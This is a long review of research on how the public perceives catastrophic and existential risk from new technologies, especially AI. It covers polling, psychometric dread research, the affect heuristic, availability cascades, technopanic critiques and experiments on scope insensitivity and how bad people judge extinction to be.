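# How the public forms beliefs about catastrophic risk from new technologies

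## What the question is and how it is studied

Researchers who work on risk perception study how people judge dangers. These judgments can differ a good deal from the actual size of the dangers. Psychologists built much of the field's theory around nuclear power, and later researchers applied it to gene technology, nanotechnology and climate change. Recent work mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI). One strand of the research covers how ordinary people come to believe, doubt or ignore the claim that a new technology could cause a catastrophe.

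People's answers to pollsters can look contradictory. In the poll behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters in the United States called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the whole sample called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The magazine interprets this as not caring, but other explanations also fit the results. Some of these voters may have used "likely" loosely. Some may think the danger is real but believe their vote could not change it, and others may have had more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of how people judge danger and surveys that measure different kinds of answer separately.

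### Why an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to judge

Most estimates of danger rely on records of past events. Insurers, for example, use last year's car crashes to predict roughly how many will happen next year. Nobody has such a record for a catastrophe that would end or cripple civilisation, but for natural hazards, humanity's long survival can serve as a substitute. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) points out that humanity has survived the risk of asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that neither will destroy it in the next hundred. New technologies are threats "we have no track record of surviving", so past survival is little evidence that humanity will survive them. People usually manage danger by waiting for an accident and then fixing what went wrong, which also fails if the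 accident leaves nobody to learn from it.

Researchers use the term P(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will bring about human extinction or something comparably final. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Any number is therefore rough, because it depends on that person's guesses about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

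A very small risk estimate may be falsely reassuring, because the analysis behind it could contain a mistake. Bostrom takes this argument from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If *p* is the chance of disaster when the analysis is sound, *q* the chance when it is flawed, and *f* the chance that it is flawed, then the overall chance of disaster is (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *q*. Suppose *p* is one in a million, *f* one in a thousand and *q* one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 parts come from the possible mistake. A layperson who is not reassured by "one in a million" is therefore not being foolish. But the same calculation applies to any poorly understood technology, and its result depends heavily on *q*, for which nobody has data, so it cannot be used to decide which technology to fear.

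People who cannot judge a claim themselves usually ask someone who can, but AI experts disagree widely about the technology's risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two prominent AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The paper's survey of AI experts found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about these ideas may raise concern, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them.

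Discussion does not seem to resolve disagreements about catastrophic risk. A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. They suspect that forecasters look for confirming evidence when their forecasts can't be tested for a long time. If trained forecasters do this, there is little reason to expect the public to do better.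 Most people have to decide whom to trust, and they often follow elite cues, which are signals from a party, leader or expert about what their own side thinks.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that would kill a large share of people or cripple society. The threshold for "large" is a convention. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people today.

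An existential risk is the extreme case of a catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second outcome can leave survivors. Bostrom includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a lasting global regime that blocks further progress. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why even the simplest case can't be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe must be dying out early.

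Philosophers probably care more than most respondents about the distinction between extinction and a catastrophe that some people survive. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see a bigger difference between the first two, but he saw a bigger difference between the last two because only the death of everybody ends all later history. If Parfit was right about most people, a respondent who ticks "extinction" may be thinking of something closer to a terrible war that some people survive.

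### Five things that surveys measure

Perceived likelihood is how probable a respondent says an outcome is, and expected severity is how bad they say it would be if it happened. A single question can easily mix the two. In the first study of *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that the answers might combine likelihood with impact, so in later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

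Concern is how worried a respondent says they are, and it can reasonably be high even when perceived likelihood is low. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That reading is fair, but the figure doesn't show how large people think the risk is, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

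Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about, and its measurement depends heavily on how many answers a person may give. Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and respondents must answer without a list to choose from. When each person may choose only one issue, large topics crowd out small ones. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 American voters chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Far more people name AI when they may name many issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, against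 85% for the economy. The gap between that 35% and the 6% in The Argument's poll may come largely from the question format rather than from a difference in public opinion.

Support for policy is what a respondent wants done. It requires little belief in catastrophe, since someone who worries only about fraud may still want safety standards for AI companies. Researchers should therefore ask about it separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this by having respondents rate on one seven-point scale whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and on another whether it requires regulation. The first scale cannot distinguish people who expect both great benefits and great dangers from people who expect neither, because both groups have to choose the middle.

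Carol, an invented survey respondent who runs a launderette, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at 3% and rates the severity of that outcome at ten out of ten. She is "somewhat concerned", mostly on days when she has read about it. When a pollster asks for the country's most important problem, she says electricity prices and doesn't think of AI. She strongly supports a law that would make AI companies prove their systems are safe, because it would cost her nothing and she distrusts the companies. A journalist could accurately report that Carol thinks the danger is remote, that she worries about it, that she ignores it or that she wants the government to act, even though she didn't change her mind between questions.

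### Three kinds of public claim

This report sorts the messages that reach someone like Carol into three kinds. A warning of catastrophe is a claim that a technology could do harm on the scale defined above. The best-known one about AI is the May 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The overhype claim is that a technology is much less capable than its makers or critics say. The present-harms-first claim is that only present harms deserve attention, whatever the technology may do later. Present harms are damage that a technology already does or is about to do, such as bias, job loss or harm to children.

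Overhype is a claim about what AI can do, while present-harms-first is a claim about which problems deserve attention first, though newspapers often treat the two as one sceptical position. Tests of what a system can do may support or weaken the overhype claim, but they cannot settle what deserves attention, which depends partly on values. A person can also hold one view without the other. An engineer may think that companies oversell today's chatbots and still want governments to prepare for stronger systems. A campaigner against biased hiring software may think AI is extremely capable and, for that reason, want everyone to focus on what it is doing to job applicants now.

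The two claims also affect the warning differently. If a technology is much weaker than people say, catastrophe is less likely, at least in the near future. Present-harms-first doesn't change the likelihood. People can also take present harms seriously without accepting the exclusive focus of present-harms-first, because, as Hoes and Gilardi note, present and catastrophic risks do not necessarily exclude each other.

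People who argue that present harms should take priority often also predict that talk of extinction makes audiences less concerned about those harms. Experiments can test this prediction, called the distraction hypothesis, but they can't settle which harms should take priority.

### How surveys and experiments work

An ordinary survey records opinions without showing what caused them. If readers of alarming articles worry more than other people, the articles may have worried them, or worried people may seek out alarming articles. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to groups, giving the groups different messages and comparing their answers. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines,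 to provide a baseline. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been similar in age, politics and earlier worries, apart from chance differences. A gap in their answers too large to be explained by chance must then come from the headlines.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspect of a subject a message stresses. For example, people who read about extinction may answer differently from people who read about bias. The questionnaire can also shift answers. Roser notes that many people choose a middle option when offered one, as 37% did in a recent Pew Research Center survey. Pollsters sometimes guard against such effects by varying the questionnaire, as AP-NORC (2025) did by reading the answer options to half its sample in reverse order.

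Chance also makes every sample differ a little from the population. A confidence interval is a range around a result that allows for this. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With the 1,289 adults in AP-NORC's poll, the formula gives a margin of at most 2.7 percentage points. AP-NORC published 3.8, largely because pollsters weight answers to make a sample match the population, and weighting makes the estimate less precise. So when 30% of the sample said that the country was heading in the right direction, the interval ran from about 26% to 34%. The margin on a change between two such polls is wider by a factor of √2, or about 5.4 points, so a four-point rise may be due to chance. The interval accounts only for chance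 in who is sampled, and Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties add other errors.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot run dozens of comparisons and report only the ones that came out well. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three studies. A result usually counts as statistically significant if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the message had no effect. At that standard, 69 tests would produce three or four false alarms on average even if no headline changed anyone's mind. The researchers therefore also report probabilities corrected for the number of tests. For one effect, the correction raised the probability from 0.04, just under the 5% threshold, to 0.25, well above it.

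Poll results also depend on who answers. For a probability sample, pollsters recruit people at random from the population, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, whereas anyone can join an opt-in panel. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, the figure was 3%. A probability sample is much better for finding out how many people hold a belief, especially a rare or extreme one.

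Experiments depend less on representative samples. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an opt-in platform, but random assignment still made the comparison between groups fair. It did not guarantee that people outside the panel would react as strongly to the same headlines, or that anyone's reaction would last beyond the questionnaire.

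## The view that dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm

According to the best-known theory of risk perception, people judge a technology mostly by how it feels to them and only loosely by how likely it is to hurt anyone. A technology that seems deadly, uncontrollable and new will alarm people even if it kills few of them, while the same people accept cars, which kill many. Decades of surveys and experiments support this theory. Some writers also conclude that fear of AI is one more panic over an unfamiliar machine, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

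### From accident statistics to questionnaires

The research began with an attempt to measure attitudes to risk without surveying the public. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) assumed that society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and danger through trial and error. Researchers could then infer those balances from accident statistics, a method known as revealed preference. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure and concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones they can't easily avoid, such as using electricity.

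His method treats whatever people have put up with as what they want. But someone who bought a car in the 1950s may not have known how often cars killed people, and couldn't have chosen one with airbags.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, including Paul Slovic, used rating scales to measure how people see dangers, an approach called the psychometric paradigm. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study as closely as they could with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

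Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. One group scored each item's benefits to society and another group scored the risk of dying from it. The lowest item got a 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky as that got a 20. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity ought to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These are the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave to two of the items:

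| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Immediate to delayed death | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Known to unknown, for the people at risk | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Calm to dread | 5.3 | 2.6 |
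| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The nine scales overlap a good deal. For example, when people think that those at risk don't understand a danger, they usually think that scientists understand it less well too. These two scales had a correlation of 0.85 across the 30 items, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps. It gives each scale a "loading" on each dimension, which shows how closely the two are related. The researchers name each dimension based on the scales with high loadings, so the names are interpretations.

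Fischhoff and his colleagues found two dimensions of perceived risk. They called one "dread risk" because it combined gut-level dread with catastrophic and fatal consequences. The other, "unknown risk", covered dangers that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. In later studies, which Slovic summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), dread risk also included a lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits.

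Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, least voluntary, least controllable and newest of the 30 risks, and the most likely to be fatal when something goes wrong. They gave it a risk score of 64, against 50 for motor vehicles, which kill far more people. Only handguns scored higher, at 77. The ranking of the 30 risks had changed little since 1978 (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83).

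In 1978, people wanted bigger safety improvements for activities that seemed riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In the 2013 replication, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average thought their risk was about acceptable. With only 30 items and 75 people, the weak correlations could be a fluke, but they are a reason not to assume that people who rate a technology as very risky also want something done about it.

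Some evidence also suggests that a technology's name alone can put people off. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology they described. This fits the dread theory well, but people who learn the name may also think of things the numbers leave out, such as waste, or may not believe the numbers.

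### Why laypeople and experts rank dangers differently

In the most famous comparison, from Slovic's 1987 article, League members and college students both ranked nuclear power first among 30 risks, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed annual death counts.

In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) reports that surveys have consistently found that the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky but medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much less so. Most radiation experts disagree with the public on all four. All four involve radiation, so physical danger alone can't explain why the public treats them so differently. Slovic points to trust as one factor, and patients may well trust their doctors more than they trust the managers of a nuclear plant.

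*Rating the Risks* (1979), an earlier study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, suggests that the gap isn't simply due to the public getting the numbers wrong. Laypeople in the study expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than the other items, but still ranked it as the riskiest. They were probably thinking of a year with a catastrophic accident.

Death counts also leave out whether the victims chose the risk and whether they shared in the benefits. A reasonable person may care about both, so ranking risks differently from their death counts isn't necessarily a mistake. Death counts are even less useful for catastrophic risk, because there are no deaths to count from a catastrophe that has never happened.

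### Feeling as a shortcut

The ratings show which dangers people fear but not how they arrive at their judgments. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base these judgments on a quick sense of whether something is good or bad, which psychologists call affect. Their evidence starts from the observation that people often judge riskier technologies to be less useful. Among technologies still in use, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because useful technologies can be dangerous or safe, but dangerous and useless ones tend to get banned. A single feeling behind both judgments could explain the mismatch, since someone who likes nuclear power will call it useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will call it useless and dangerous.

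To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds per rating, with a countdown on the screen. If people rely more on feeling when they are rushed, the link between low risk and high benefit should be stronger in the second group.

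Time pressure made the correlation between risk and benefit ratings more negative for 19 of the 23 items. The average correlation was −0.12 among students with unlimited time and −0.37 among rushed students. For alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power plants from −0.07 to −0.30. The sample was small, though. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student, the averages were −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

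A second experiment in the same paper has since been retested on a much larger scale. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) gave 1,552 people in the United States and Britain short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the risks or the benefits as high or low. People who read that the risks were high rated the benefits lower, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits. People who read that the benefits were high rated the risks lower. Only the texts about low benefits didn't change the other rating. Advertising how useful a product is may therefore also make it seem safer.

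Efendić and colleagues warn that their result does not show that feeling is the mechanism. A person could reach an overall verdict on nuclear power by reasoning, then use it to answer questions about both risks and benefits. The pattern also depends on how researchers ask. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, one group rated risks and another rated benefits, and each was told to ignore the other side. The two sets of ratings were unrelated.

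If feeling governs judgment, frightened people should also give little weight to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that they do. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments. One asked people how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. People offered about the same amount when the probability of cancer was ten times higher, although removing the risk should then have been worth roughly ten times more, since expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. In the other experiment, people demanded about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1% or 100%.

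Insensitivity to probability can lead people to underreact to a risk as well as exaggerate it. If people pay the same to remove a small risk and one ten times as large, they may be paying too much for the small one or too little for the large one. Sunstein himself notes that people who neglect probability may also treat a substantial risk as if it did not exist. Someone who hears that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might react as if the chance were 50% or as if it were zero.

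### What averages hide

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. Nine psychometric scales accounted for 81.8% of the variation in how risky the items seemed on average. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that averaging people's ratings makes the psychometric model look more successful than it is, because it removes the disagreements between people before anyone tries to explain them.

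Among students without time pressure, Finucane and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between ratings of risk and benefit when they first averaged everyone's ratings for each item. Within a single student's ratings, the correlation was −0.33 on average. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in one rating that the other accounts for, which falls from about 38% to about 11%. The psychometric model therefore explains why a country fears nuclear power more than bicycles much better than it explains why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour does not.

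Unfamiliarity also looks like the weaker part of the theory. In Hussain and colleagues' data, a dimension resembling dread had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained barely more of the variation in the ratings than the third or fourth, and it did not match "unknown risk" well. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of how people saw the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, did not clearly find the two classic dimensions. Dread predicts perceived risk partly because of how it is measured. On one of its scales, people rate how fatal the consequences are, which is not very different from rating how risky the hazard is.

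The evidence for the theory in the case of AI is mixed so far. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards, such as phishing, malware and identity theft. Generative AI was the only one rated high in both dread and unfamiliarity, as nuclear power used to be. The theory predicts that such a hazard will seem especially risky, but generative AI and ordinary internet browsing had the lowest risk ratings of the seven. Across the hazards, perceived risk rose with dread and had little to do with unfamiliarity.

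Participants had read that generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images and videos. They were probably comparing a chatbot with the theft of their bank password, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would rate an AI system that escaped human control.

Research on other uses of AI has found similar results. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that people's overall opinion of AI applications depends more on how useful they seem than on fear of harm. The study he describes, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used the psychometric approach. A companion paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), found that academic AI experts saw lower risks than the public did and gave risk less weight relative to benefit, much as radiation experts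 do with nuclear power.

Whether knowledge reduces alarm depends on what people know. In the survey of AI experts mentioned earlier, those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least concerned. Someone can know how to build a system without knowing the arguments for why it might be dangerous. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, lists familiarity and trust among the main influences on perceived risk, but found a lack of systematic research on how these perceptions form.

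### How alarm spreads

People usually hear about a new technology from others. They also judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that, because of this shortcut, talking about a danger can make it seem more plausible, which leads people to talk about it more.

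Such a cascade keeps going because people learn from what others appear to believe and hide their doubts to protect their reputations. Suppose three customers tell Carol, the launderette owner, that AI could wipe out humanity. She treats this as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three read the same article. A fourth customer has doubts but keeps quiet because he doesn't want to seem callous about everyone's children. Carol notices that nobody disagrees, and she repeats the claim to the next customer. Kuran and Sunstein add that activists, whom they call "availability entrepreneurs", deliberately try to set off such cascades.

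Their examples include the fear in the late 1970s over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on a chemical dump. To limit the damage from cascades, they propose shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people easy access to a scientific database about risks. But they accept that some campaigns do good. Carol would have gone through the same steps if the article had been correct, so a belief that spread through a cascade may still be true. A cascade can also spread reassurance, if worried people keep quiet.

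Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) described a wider process in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Most people learn of an accident or a scientific report through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom selects some details and adds an interpretation. Strong public reactions can then cause further damage, such as lost sales, lawsuits or new regulation, which may do more harm than the original event. The same process can also make people underestimate a danger, as long happened with radon in homes. The framework is useful for tracing how news of a risk spreads, but researchers can't call a reaction "amplified" without knowing how strong it should have been. Kasperson and his colleagues could compare fears of radiation with estimates of radiation deaths, whereas there is no agreed estimate for a catastrophe from AI.

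### The technopanic argument

Some critics of AI warnings combine these ideas, arguing that people fear AI because it is new and poorly understood, that the media profit from the fear, and that politicians respond with bad laws. In a post titled *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in 20 years.

Similar complaints are much older than ChatGPT. *Perils of Risk Avoidance*, published in *Regulation* in 1980, said that public apprehension was greatest where public understanding was smallest, and gave nuclear power and cancer-causing chemicals as examples. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) argued more carefully that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but conspicuous dangers and to the hard-to-estimate dangers of "frontier technologies", and does too little about the risks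 from cars and diet.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) give the fullest statement of this view about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, and they trace the current one through the news. In June 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. In early 2023, a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and in June *Time* promoted a cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They argue that news outlets were competing to make the most outlandish claim, and they worry that lawmakers will respond with rules that stop useful inventions.

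Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. They object to a style of argument whose signs, they say, include quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. But an accurate warning about a very large danger could have all of these signs, because a person who believed on good evidence that a technology might kill everyone would probably sound apocalyptic and ask for sweeping controls.

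Their evidence about the media is also incomplete. They quote a selection of striking headlines and essays, which shows that alarming coverage existed. They would need a systematic count of articles to show how common it was, and experiments to show how it affected readers.

Calling a reaction a panic also assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. A list of past technopanics can't settle the dispute, because it includes only alarms that turned out to be false. It leaves out correct warnings, such as the one public health scientists gave in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison the population.

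People on both sides of arguments about technological risk tend to assume that the public has its priorities wrong because it misjudges the size of the danger. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that campaigns to raise awareness of AI risk and campaigns to calm fears of nuclear power both rest on this assumption. Neither side has a record against which to check the public's beliefs about catastrophic risk from AI. Dread and unfamiliarity may therefore explain why some people are alarmed, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

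The public is also probably not panicking. In The Argument's poll, most of the voters who said extinction from AI was likely did not name AI as a top issue, which is hard to explain with a theory of excessive alarm.

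## The view that people neglect disasters they have never seen

Many people who study catastrophic risk think that the public reacts too little to it, and that the mental shortcut that makes people overestimate how common murder is also makes them overlook disasters that have never happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. He later became one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, but the chapter relies mostly on psychology experiments, and most of it would apply equally well to nuclear war or engineered viruses.

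### Disasters without precedent

The availability heuristic helps spread alarm, but it can also produce neglect. Yudkowsky gives the example that R is more often the third letter than the first in English words of three or more letters, yet most people guess the opposite because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park". People make similar mistakes about causes of death. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated strongly with how much two newspapers reported each cause of death (0.85 and 0.89).

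If people judge how likely an event is by recalling examples, an event with no examples should seem less likely than it is. The closest evidence in Yudkowsky's chapter comes from floods. Many people turn down flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can increase total damage for a similar reason. They stop the small floods that kept people careful, so the rare large floods do much more harm. Yudkowsky concludes that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

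How people respond to flood risk may be a poor guide to how they think about extinction. People may refuse flood insurance for other reasons, such as expecting the government to pay for repairs. Films also give people many imaginary examples of the end of the world, although Yudkowsky suspects that they mislead viewers because the world usually gets saved. If imaginary examples can shape beliefs about risk, vivid stories should raise concern about AI, and the survey results in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggest that they do.

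*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by asking people how likely they think extinction is. The median answer for roughly the next hundred years was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one. About three quarters of participants in each sample gave an estimate of at least 1%. These estimates are not low. Even the American median was close to that of the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

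The samples were small (185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese participants, all from online panels), and the estimates were easily changed. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some Americans a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying the likelihood of an event by the harm it would do. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among those who took the lesson and 12% among those who did not. People probably don't have a fixed estimate in mind. Still, if availability made extinction seem negligible to them, few would answer even 5%.

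### Why larger disasters do not feel much worse

People may accept that a disaster is possible without grasping how large it would be. In a 1993 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax each person would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The first group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year and offered $80 on average. The second group offered $78 to save 20,000 birds. The third offered $88 to save 200,000, which was 10% more than the first group offered to save a hundredth as many.

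Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and offer an amount based on how the picture makes them feel. Other researchers think people are paying for the satisfaction of doing something good, or have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever they are asked.

The same thing happens with human lives. In another study in the chapter, researchers varied the death rate they attributed to chlorinated drinking water. When the rate was about 600 times higher, people offered only four times as much to remove the risk ($15.23 instead of $3.78). If concern grew at the same pace for larger disasters, which is a crude assumption, one that killed eight billion people would seem less than three times as bad as one that killed 80 million. Since people also respond weakly to changes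 in probability, as in the experiments with arsenic and electric shocks, they may barely notice differences in expected deaths.

Yudkowsky thinks the prospect of extinction also triggers a "different mode of thinking". He has heard people who would never hurt a child suggest that humanity may not deserve to survive. He bases this on conversations and gives no figures for how common the reaction is.

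An important limitation of the bird experiment is that each participant saw only one number, and 2,000 dead birds sounds like a lot to someone who has nothing to compare it with. Coleman and colleagues tested what happens when people do have a comparison. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. In half of the design, participants first answered a question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%.

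People give more weight to scale when they have a smaller disaster to compare. Their threshold was still high, since a 9.5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 760 million expected deaths.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's guess that most people see less difference between near-extinction and extinction than between peace and near-extinction.

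The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Participants also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then examined whether people find extinction *uniquely* bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors.

Researchers recruited 1,251 British participants and asked a control group to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. About 83% of the control group ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

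People who only count deaths should choose the first difference, which at today's population is 6.4 billion lives, compared with 1.6 billion for the second. The second difference matters more to those who care mainly about humanity's future, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Only 23% of the control participants who answered this question chose the second, so Parfit was right that most people would choose the first.

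Four other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third group was asked in a short text to remember the long-term consequences and reminded that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. The fourth was told that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, excluding those who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order.

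| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

All of these increases over the control group were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. Among Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 37% in the control version and 77% in the version with a near-perfect future. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, which did not prompt them about the future.

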